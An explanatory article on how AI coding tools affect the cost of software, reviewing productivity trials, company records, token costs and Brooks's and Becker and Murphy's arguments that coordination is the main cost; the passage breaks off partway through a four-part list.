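# AI coding tools and the cost of software: writing code, coordinating the work, and the demand for developers

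## How software is made and where its cost lies

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test computer code, either by completing what a developer types or by following instructions in ordinary language. GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code, launched the first widely adopted one, Copilot, in June 2022. By 2025 about 90% of the world's developers used AI at work, according to a Google Cloud survey that *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites. The tools have cut the time it takes to produce code, but economists and software researchers disagree about how this affects the cost of software people can use. Some expect the whole product to get cheaper, while others think the cost moves to deciding what to build, checking the result and keeping everyone involved in agreement.

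Most of that cost is people's time, so the dispute turns on who spends hours on a piece of software, and at which step.

### One feature, from request to use

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and its customers ask for a way to download a year's invoices as one spreadsheet. The feature takes 100 hours of work, including everyone's time and the first year of upkeep. The company and the hours are invented, but the steps in the work are typical.

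The work starts with requirements, the decisions about what the software should do. A product manager talks to customers, then meets with a developer and a designer to settle questions such as whether cancelled invoices appear, which currency to use, and who is allowed to download the file. Some questions won't occur to anyone until much later. The answers go into an issue, a written task in the project's tracker, and a developer takes it on. This stage might take about 20 hours.

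The next step is authoring, which means turning a decision about what to build into working code. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's code, and writes, runs and corrects the code there. They save the work in commits, each a reversible set of changes with a short description. Authoring takes 30 hours. The developer then spends another 2 hours bundling the commits into a pull request (PR), a request for colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the shared code.

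A second developer then does the code review, which means reading the changes, asking questions, sending some changes back and finally merging them. This takes 8 hours, including the time the code's author spends on replies. Testing takes 20 hours, partly for automated tests and partly for a tester who tries awkward cases, such as a customer with 40,000 invoices. An engineer spends 5 hours on the release, the packaged version that customers receive. The whole process, from the request to the software's use, is called delivery. Upkeep then takes 15 hours in the first year, because a tax form changes and a few customers find bugs.

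Real projects are less orderly. Tests often come before review, and a reviewer's question can reopen the requirements. Every step also has a coordination cost, which is the time people spend agreeing, informing each other and waiting. Timesheets do not list this time separately.

### How much of the work is writing code

Thirty percent is a fair guess, perhaps a generous one, for the share of developers' time spent writing code. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had divided their previous five working days among sixteen activities. Coding new features took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and other communication (12%). Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. These figures are approximate, because only about 8% of the invited developers completed the survey and Microsoft was in the middle of a security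 push.

Other estimates are higher, and much of the difference comes from what people count as coding. In a 2026 account of how it measures productivity, Microsoft estimates that developers across the industry spend roughly 15% of their day writing new code, or 25–30% if testing and debugging are included. *Knowledge Activation* cites figures from 11% to more than 60%, with the high end including debugging and refactoring (reworking existing code without changing what it does). Estimates of review time also vary. The 5% in Microsoft's survey would be two hours of a 40-hour week, but *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a 2013 figure of 6.4 hours, and adds that managers tend to leave review out of their plans.

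Another problem is that these figures are shares of a developer's week, which includes mentoring, training and presentations that belong to no particular feature, and leaves out the work of the product manager and the tester. *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey (extended version)* (2014) comes closer to the invented example because it reports how teams divided their effort by phase: 31% on development, 14% on testing, 12% each on requirements and design, and 11% on maintenance. That survey was done well before the AI tools appeared. A more recent breakdown by the market research firm IDC, reported by the technology site ITC.ua, gives far more weight to the late steps. In it, developers spent 16% of their time on application development, 12% on deploying code and 12% on monitoring how applications perform.

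The consultancy Bain & Company has a similar-looking figure, 25% to 35% for writing and testing code, but it is a share of the calendar time from first idea to launch, not of the hours worked. The invoice feature could take 100 hours of work and still need ten weeks if the pull request sits for days before anyone opens it. A tool can reduce the hours of work without shortening the calendar time, or the reverse.

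The share of time spent writing code limits how much a coding tool can save. If writing code takes 30 of the 100 hours needed to build a feature, a tool that eliminated that work and changed nothing else would make the feature 30% cheaper. If it takes 11 hours, the tool could save at most 11%.

### Three generations of tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations by how much of the software production process each can do.

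Autocomplete, which is how Copilot began, suggests the next lines as the developer types. The developer still decides on every line and does all the later work by hand, so in the invoice example the tool affects only the 30 hours spent writing code.

Synchronous agents spread from early 2025. The developer describes a change, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer watches and steers. In the paper's scheme, these agents produce the code and file edits, subject to the developer's approval, and help prepare commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising the changes.

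A developer gives an asynchronous agent a task and gets back a finished pull request. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. Developers assign issues to it as they would to a colleague, and it edits and tests the code on a remote machine, then notifies them when there is work to review. For the invoice feature, the 30 hours of authoring would shrink to the time it takes to write a clear task and check the result. The developer can also do other work while the agent runs. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described giving an agent a task, going to meetings and returning to results ready for review.

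The two kinds of agent overlap, since Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. Demirer and colleagues described the tools of 2025, none of which did the release itself. Their scheme begins with lines of code, so it leaves out requirements.

### Three meanings of "shift"

Suppose AI cuts the time spent writing the invoice feature from 30 hours to 10. The claim that AI has shifted the cost of software could then mean any of three things, with very different consequences.

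One possibility is that the other steps still take 70 hours, so the total falls to 80 and the feature is a fifth cheaper. The other steps then rise from 70% of the work to 87.5%, but only because the total is smaller. Nobody has spent more hours on them.

Alternatively, the other steps may take longer. The reviewer reads code that no colleague wrote and the tester has more to test, which together add 10 hours and bring the total to 90. This is a partial offset, because the extra work cancels half of the saving.

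If the other steps grow by 20 hours, the total is back at 100. The feature then costs as much as it did without the tool, and work has only moved from one person to another. If those steps grow by more than 20 hours, the feature costs more than before.

| Invented feature | Authoring (hours) | Everything else (hours) | Total (hours) | Share that is not authoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70% |
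| No offset | 10 | 70 | 80 | 87.5% |
| Partial offset | 10 | 80 | 90 | 88.9% |
| Full offset | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |

The last column barely helps to tell the cases apart. If developers say in a survey that they now spend almost all their time on things other than writing code, that is about as consistent with a 20% saving as with no saving. Telling the cases apart requires the total or the change in hours at the other steps.

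Few studies directly examine whether time saved writing code is offset by extra time spent on other work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) does so for six development tasks. In its second survey round, 82% of the developers said they spent less time writing code, and 69% perceived a saving across the six tasks combined. Reviewing was the only task without an average decrease. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the saving was not fully offset, at least in the respondents' own hours. But they are based on developers' impressions and would not include extra work for colleagues, such as those in customer support.

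A cheaper feature does not necessarily reduce payroll, either. If the developer uses the 20 free hours to start on the next request, the company spends the same amount and gets more software.

### Cheaper per what

Even when the total cost is known, whether software has become cheaper depends on the unit of output. In the full-offset case, the feature takes 100 hours with or without AI. If the developer working alone wrote 2,000 lines in four pull requests, and the AI version has 4,000 lines in eight, the labor cost halves per line, from three minutes to a minute and a half, and per pull request, from 25 hours to 12.5. The cost per release does not change. The cost per unit of value depends on whether customers wanted the spreadsheet, which none of these figures measure. If 200 customers use it, it took half an hour of work for each. If the team misread the request and only 50 use it, it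 took two hours for each.

Companies report cost per pull request, often counting only the AI bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that makes sense at JetBrains, a maker of developer tools. The study matched the commits of 404 engineers over five weeks with their use of tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI providers bill. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens, commits were only about 10% higher. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Some of the tokens went to work that never becomes a commit. In a company survey, technical staff said they also used agents for analysis, research and planning. The data did not include the engineers' own time, which Agarwal and colleagues call the larger cost, so dividing tokens by commits leaves out most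 of the cost and an unknown part of the output.

A count of hours misses some costs. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists training, guidelines, security reviews and the approval of models, as well as licences and usage charges, which can vary widely between runs of an agent.

The invented example gives the baseline as 100 hours. In a real project that has used AI from the start, nobody observes how long the work would have taken without it, so someone has to guess. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. Six students built a working assistant for newcomers to a code base, logging 35.2 hours and US$69 of tool costs. The researchers estimated that professionals without AI would have needed 329 hours, and first reported that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. They later corrected two mistakes, which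 lowered the ratio to 9.9. They had priced the AI by the token although the students' coding agent ran on a flat subscription, and they had valued the professionals' time at big-city wages. The 329 hours remain a retrospective guess, which matters more than either mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that has estimated the hours saved on OpenAI's Codex code, calls its own estimates an upper bound for a related reason, which is that without AI, engineers would have built less or built differently.

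### How researchers measure the effect

Three research designs supply most of the stronger evidence, and they differ in how much of the chain they cover.

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who may use the tool, so on average the two groups differ only in that. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task, a change spanning ten files, and let half of them use AI features. Those engineers were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Timing stopped at each engineer's last action in the code editor, so such a trial gives good evidence about how far the 30 hours would fall but doesn't measure the effect on the reviewer afterwards.

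Researchers can estimate a tool's effect without random assignment by matching each person who adopts it with a similar person who did not, then following both. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each adopter with someone equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier, because an apparent non-adopter in 2025 might have been using AI undetected. This method can overstate the effect, since people may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products unrelated to AI and found very small effects. Their data range from lines of code to releases, so they can measure how much of a gain at one step carries through to the next.

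A staggered difference-in-differences design compares the change among early adopters of a tool with the change over the same months among those who adopt it later or never. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied this design to open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The result depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. Nobody can observe this directly.

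He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also relied on differences in timing, at a company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. They compared how many pull requests each of 802 developers got merged in a given period before and after starting to use AI. These counts don't measure hours, but they can still help assess the offset. If a whole company finishes twice as many pull requests in the same working time, the hours per pull request have halved, including the extra reviewing. That is a real saving only if a pull request still represents as much work as before, and developers can also meet a target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

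## What experiments show about the cost of writing code

### Time, output and value

A developer who is more productive with AI may finish a task sooner, finish more tasks, or do more valuable work. Researchers have measured all of these and more. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on coding assistants, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or something close to it. A single study typically used about five.

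Time per fixed task is how long a developer needs for work specified in advance. Output per developer is the number of units finished in a week or month, usually merged pull requests. Demirer and colleagues used such counts for their 100,000 GitHub developers, as did the company that told its engineers to double their output. Value is what the finished work is worth to the employer or to the people who use it, and it is much harder to measure.

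These measures can give very different results. Suppose a developer at the invoicing company wants an internal page that shows which customers download the new spreadsheet. Building it by hand would take 20 hours, so nobody has done it. With an agent it takes 2. Time per task has fallen by 18 hours and the developer's output has risen by one pull request, but the company hasn't saved 18 hours, because it was never going to spend the 20. It has spent 2 hours that would otherwise have gone to something else. If people choose their work sensibly, the page is worth less than 20 hours of the developer's time, or someone would have built it already, and at least 2, or the developer wouldn't have built it now. The net gain is therefore between 0 and 18 hours.

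METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked out the general case in its post *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the factor by which AI raises productivity. In the post's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Without AI, the engineer splits the day evenly between the two and finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and the engineer, still splitting the day evenly, finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

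With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken twelve hours, an uplift of 50%. If doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, the rise in value must lie between those figures. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of everything in eight hours but preferred to write eight pull requests, so the new day is worth at least 33% more than the old one. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new day's work in eight hours but preferred to write four documents and four pull requests, so the new day is worth at most 50% more. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the rise is 41%.

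The range widens as the tool improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task people do only because AI has made it quick. The time uplift on such a task is very high, and the value uplift is much lower.

Konüs used this reasoning in 1924 for price indices, which have the same difficulty when shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. METR's version uses hours instead of prices. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) presents the reasoning for any number of tasks, assuming a person gets as much value as possible from a fixed amount of time. It fails if people misjudge how much AI helps them, because they will then choose the wrong tasks. METR acknowledges that this and other complications could even reverse the order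 of the three figures.

METR applies the argument to Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR objects that people bring Claude the parts of a job where it helps most. Someone may translate a paragraph five times as fast, for example, while the rest of a translator's work takes as long as before. The same objection applies to any estimate for software that starts from the tasks developers chose to give an AI.

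### Trials of the first assistants

The first widely quoted result came from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), in which developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript 56% faster than developers without it. The developers could see the automatic tests for the task, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. Paradis and colleagues add that the participants came from a freelancing site and that about half earned less than $10,000 a year.

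Paradis and colleagues based their Google trial on that task but wanted something closer to a company's daily work. Each engineer got an unfinished change of 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that stores log messages, update the tests and make them all pass. The AI group used three in-house features from mid-2024: autocomplete, a paste function that adapts code to its surroundings, and a box for describing a change in ordinary language.

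Engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. The headline figure of 21% is adjusted for seniority and for how many hours a day each person usually codes. With that adjustment, the 95% interval ran from about 40% less time to 3% more, so Paradis and colleagues could not rule out that the features made no difference. They were also testing their own employer's tools.

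In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work rather than a single task. They combined experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers. Each company randomly chose who could use Copilot, or who could use it first, and the researchers counted pull requests. The tool offered only autocomplete.

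Many developers who were offered Copilot never tried it. At Microsoft, where the experiment began in September 2022, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails the following February raised the share to about 42%. Soon afterwards the group without access asked for Copilot too, and the experiment ended. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, then scaled up the difference to reflect how many had taken up the offer. They estimate that using Copilot raised completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Counts of output are noisy, and at Microsoft individual developers merged no pull requests in nearly two thirds of weeks.

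The Google and Copilot results are closer than they look, because a developer who finishes 26% more pull requests in the same working time spends 21% less time on each. But the results differ on who gains most. In the Copilot experiments, newer and more junior developers gained most, and there was no significant effect for senior ones. At Google, there was weak evidence of the opposite. Neither sample was large enough to settle the question.

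### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how AI affects developers working on code they know extremely well. METR recruited 16 developers, each with an average of five years on a large open-source project, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real bugs and feature requests they meant to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

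This design fixes the tasks before anyone knows which will involve AI, so a developer doesn't look more productive for splitting one pull request into three or writing twice as many lines. The recorded time covered each developer's own work, including changes a reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's time.

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

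The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, the researchers found evidence for five: developers expected too much of the AI, knew their projects too well to need much help, worked in very large code bases (1.1 million lines on average), got unreliable output, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better.

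Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, which might explain the slowdown, but those who had used it slowed down about as much, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Developers may also have done more than the task required when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work on AI tasks, although those who reported doing extra work slowed down less than the others. The estimate also depends somewhat on how it is adjusted. The raw gap was 34%, which falls to 19% after adjusting for the AI tasks having turned out slightly harder.

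Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models they tested are also long out of date. The finding about perception has lasted better. Skilled people using a tool on their own work misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points and got the direction wrong.

### METR's second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial largely failed, and the reasons matter more than its results. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR paid the developers $50 an hour.

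The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to show it were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

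For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks that take just as long with AI, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Together they take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

However, the missing tasks may bias the estimates of time saved and value gained by different amounts. If the developer would never have done the 20-hour task by hand, it is like the internal page at the invoicing company, and a trial that included it would overstate the benefit.

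METR's data had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. Some developers ran an agent on one task while doing another, so nobody could tell how long either took. The lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part for reasons unrelated to AI. METR believes developers were probably faster in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much faster.

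A reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives METR's explanation some support. It puts the saving at 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. So the developers had some sense of where AI would help, which is why holding back tasks is a problem. The reanalysis also gives 25% for the developer who gained most, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably high partly by luck. None of these estimates measures the gain on tasks that developers didn't submit.

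The table applies the results of the trials that timed fixed tasks to the 30 hours of writing code in the invoicing example. Tasks in Google's trial and METR's first trial averaged two hours or less, so their results may not hold for a 30-hour feature.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Authoring, from 30 hours | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, mid-2024 | 21% less | 23.7 hours | 18.0 to 30.9 |
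| METR, early 2025 | 19% more | 35.7 hours | 30.6 to 41.7 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 24.6 hours | 18.6 to 32.7 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4% less | 28.8 hours | 25.5 to 32.7 |

Even the best case in the table, 18 hours, would make the 100-hour feature only 12% cheaper, assuming no other step took longer.

### Company records at Microsoft

If developers refuse to work without AI, researchers need another way to measure its effect. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, argue that taking Copilot away from a random group of engineers would measure the harm of losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one. Instead, they compared each engineer with the same engineer in other weeks, using records of 16,223 engineers at Microsoft over 43 weeks of 2025.

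Comparing engineers with themselves removes differences in skill, role and team, but in a busy week an engineer may both use Copilot more and finish more work. So the researchers also held constant the hours each engineer spent in a code editor and a web browser each week. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use, and 40.5% more in the heaviest weeks. If pull requests stayed the same size, the 40.5% increase means about 29% less coding time per pull request.

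Several checks support the idea that Copilot itself raised engineers' output. Using Copilot in Word or Outlook barely predicted more pull requests, which suggests that engineers weren't simply having energetic weeks in which they used every kind of AI. The link between an engineer's Copilot use and colleagues' output was only 1–2%. If a team deadline explained the pattern, that link should have been about as strong as the link with the engineer's own output. Engineers also gave more reviews in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they don't seem to have written more by reviewing less.

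Comparing weeks is still no substitute for random assignment, because engineers choose when to use Copilot and may choose it when the work comes in small, clear pieces that would have gone quickly anyway. Heilman and colleagues checked for smaller pull requests and easier types of task and judged the results consistent with a real gain, but they acknowledge that nobody can test the underlying assumption directly. They may also have understated the effect by holding coding time constant, since their estimate leaves out any hours Copilot freed up.

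The next generation of tools, agents that run from a text terminal, arrived at Microsoft at the start of 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies engineers there who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who used neither. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found no effect.

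That 24% came on top of any gain from the older Copilot features, which all the engineers already had. The gain lasted through the four months of data. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference within the margin of error. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by contrast, the gains of open-source projects that adopted Cursor had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because of the newer tools and because a project's average falls as less keen users join.

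The engineers in these studies chose to adopt the tools, and the researchers work for a company that sells them. Both facts affect how far the size of the gain can be trusted. Changes in the work engineers take on may matter as much. In a survey, some engineers said they now made larger changes they would never have taken on before, built prototypes, and wrote tools and documents for their teams. Some of the extra pull requests are therefore work the company had previously chosen to do without.

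### What developers and AI judges estimate

Surveys can collect estimates of value, which pull request records don't contain. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, and that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. The argument about substitution predicts this gap between speed and value.

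METR is wary of its survey results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who know how badly developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI tools, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

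Company surveys tend to be positive too. In *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), 89% of responses described Claude Code as contributing moderately or significantly to efficiency. But six rounds of questions to 500 participants produced only 405 responses, and the results concern code-related tasks, which make up 30–40% of project time. Wittig and colleagues found that reported effects across the research were mostly positive, and more often so when they were based on people's impressions than on objective measurement or statistical tests.

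The JetBrains survey suggests some reasons why people misjudge the time they save. Agarwal and colleagues asked technical staff how they had lost time when using agents. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% described output that was wrong, poor, or plausible but wrong, 21% the effort of prompting and steering, and 18% the work of checking, which a few said could take longer than the time saved. People lose this time in small amounts during the day, so it may be harder to notice than a finished block of code that appears all at once. The survey's question about hours saved also covered only the respondent's own tool, so it missed time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

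An alternative is to have AI models estimate how long the work would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI had three models do this for each of the 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's Codex code from April 2025 to June 2026, then added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. The share of their working days with more than 24 hours of estimated unaided work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

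The rise is probably real, but its starting point is uncertain because it rests on 101 days of work and the share fell to 0.7% in the next quarter. The three models' estimates put the pull requests in almost the same order by size, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The estimates also cover changes nobody would have made without AI, so the totals are only an upper bound on the time saved.

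### Trials with the tools of 2026

The newest randomised experiment compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that METR published on 30 November, gave every participant eight hours of active time to make an AI model's training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

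Because the task is fixed, developers can't withhold some of their tasks, and because both groups use AI, volunteers are easier to find. But the trial compares one model with another, so it measures how quickly the tools are improving for this kind of work, not how long a person would need without AI. The task, speeding up a script, also has a clear score, unlike most requests for software.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial in India, does include a group without AI. It ran in July and August 2026 with employees of a large IT services firm. Each participant worked for a day on two blocks of seven programming tasks, adding features to an internal application whose code had never been online. Participants had either no AI, GitHub Copilot restricted to a weaker model, or Copilot with stronger models as well. Hidden tests graded their code. This design avoids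 two weaknesses of the early Copilot trial, in which developers could see the tests and the AI had probably been trained on the task. The timed blocks also keep participants from choosing only the work where AI helps, but one day in an unfamiliar application is still very different from the projects in METR's first trial.

### The price of model use

All these figures leave out what the AI itself costs. For autocomplete that was a small monthly fee. Agents read and write far more text, so a heavy user's bill can be large. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report in *Fortune* on a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, the price of the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6, that would come to about $1.4 million.

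A single task can cost very little. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot on writing code for statistical analysis. The agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much, but each additional correct answer cost between 2 cents and $1.13, depending on the model. The agent eliminated nearly all the failures in which the program didn't run, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong number. People still have to look for the remaining errors, and an hour of a researcher's time costs far more than the run.

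The price of a given level of AI ability is also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

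A company's bill may not fall at that rate, because developers move to stronger models and give agents longer jobs. If an hour of developer time costs $100, the Google estimate of 6.3 hours saved on the invoicing feature is worth $630, and the tool pays for itself as long as the tokens for that feature cost less. Cheaper tokens make that more likely for the same work. They also make it easier to justify internal pages that nobody would have built by hand.

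## The argument that coordination is the main cost

Even if an agent wrote the invoicing feature at no cost, the other 70 hours of work would remain. Many engineers and managers argue that most of this work is coordination, and that coordination was the main cost of software long before AI. The argument goes back to Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Economists have their own version.

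### Why doubling a team doesn't halve the time

Brooks objected to planning software projects in man-months, which assumes that ten people can do in one month what one person does in ten. The wages are the same either way, but the progress is the same only if the workers can split up the job and do it without talking to each other, as people picking cotton can.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks divides the added work of communication among programmers into training and keeping each other informed. Training grows in proportion to the number of people. If everyone's part of the job has to fit with everyone else's, the work of keeping each other informed grows with the number of pairs, which is n(n−1)/2 for n people. Doubling a team from five to ten people raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

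His best-known conclusion is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, only two people do any planned work that month. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month left, so the project is still late.

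The number of pairs is an upper limit on how many need to coordinate, and it doesn't measure the hours they spend doing so. Ten people form 45 pairs, but if they split into two groups of five and one person from each group handles communication between the groups, only 21 pairs have to keep each other informed. Much of a software manager's work is finding such divisions.

### Essential and accidental work

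Brooks made a separate argument, about ideas rather than people, in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulty of software into essential work, which is specifying, designing and testing a program's concepts, and accidental work, which is expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting a machine to run them. He credited high-level programming languages with raising productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental work, which left less for each later improvement to remove.

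Eliminating accidental work could raise productivity tenfold only if that work had taken at least nine tenths of all effort, and Brooks doubted that it did. He also doubted that programs could write programs from a description of the problem, except in narrow fields such as sorting. AI agents have since proved him wrong about that, but the limit on what can be gained by eliminating accidental work still holds.

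Essential work is different from coordination, because even a programmer working alone has to decide what to build and whether the design makes sense. The two are connected, because when software is too complex for one person to understand, several people have to maintain a shared understanding of it. Brooks blamed that complexity for much of the poor communication in teams. Writers today often treat the two as the same.

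### What limits specialisation

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits how far people specialise before the size of the market does. Adam Smith had explained the limit by the size of the market.

In their model, making a product requires a range of tasks, all of them necessary, which the n members of a team divide equally. Output per member rises with n, because people get better at a narrower job. Coordination cost per member also rises, because members shirk, hold out for a larger share or misinform each other. The best team size is the one at which adding another member would raise output per member by exactly as much as coordination cost per member.

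An AI tool that makes coordination easier can leave it taking up as large a share of output as before, because the best team size grows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person working alone produces 100 units a week, each member of a team of n produces 100 × n^0.2, and keeping in touch with each colleague uses up 5 units of a member's output. Output per person after coordination is then highest in a team of six, where each member produces 143 units and loses 25 to coordination. If a tool halves the loss per colleague, the best team size rises to 13, and each member produces 167 units and loses 30. Each member's output after coordination rises from 118 units to 137, but the share lost to coordination barely changes, from 17% to 18%.

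Becker and Murphy also expected teams to grow as general knowledge grows, because knowledge makes specialists more productive. AI could instead make teams smaller if it lets one person do the work of several specialists, since there would then be less to gain from adding people.

### The claim since 2025

By mid-2025 the idea had become a slogan. In *Writing Code Was Never The Bottleneck* (2025), Pedro Tavares named code review, mentoring, testing, debugging and "the human overhead of coordination and communication" as the real limits. He argues that AI makes code cheap to produce, but that understanding and trusting it now costs a team more than ever. Kellan Elliott-McCrea, in *Code has always been the easy part* (2026), expects the cost of code to fall to zero and adds that it "was still never the hard part". Rémi Louf goes further in an essay that Thomas quotes in *Today's Read*, describing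 software as what remains after a group of people has finished negotiating over what a system should do.

According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery* (2026), Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel site Agoda, thinks companies kept teams small partly because they saw communication as overhead that got in the way of coding. He argues that if the valuable work is now agreeing on what to build, communication becomes the work itself, and small teams have the advantage because five people can reach a real understanding faster than fifteen.

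The word "never" is an exaggeration. The fivefold gain that Brooks himself credits to better languages implies that expressing ideas in code once took a great deal of work. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, notes that writing code used to take more effort than reviewing it, even though reviews sat in queues. The weaker claim, that writing code is not the main limit now, doesn't depend on this history.

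These writers argue mostly from their own experience. Their case has four parts:

1. Authoring takes up a minor part of delivery time.
2. AI speeds up mainly authoring.
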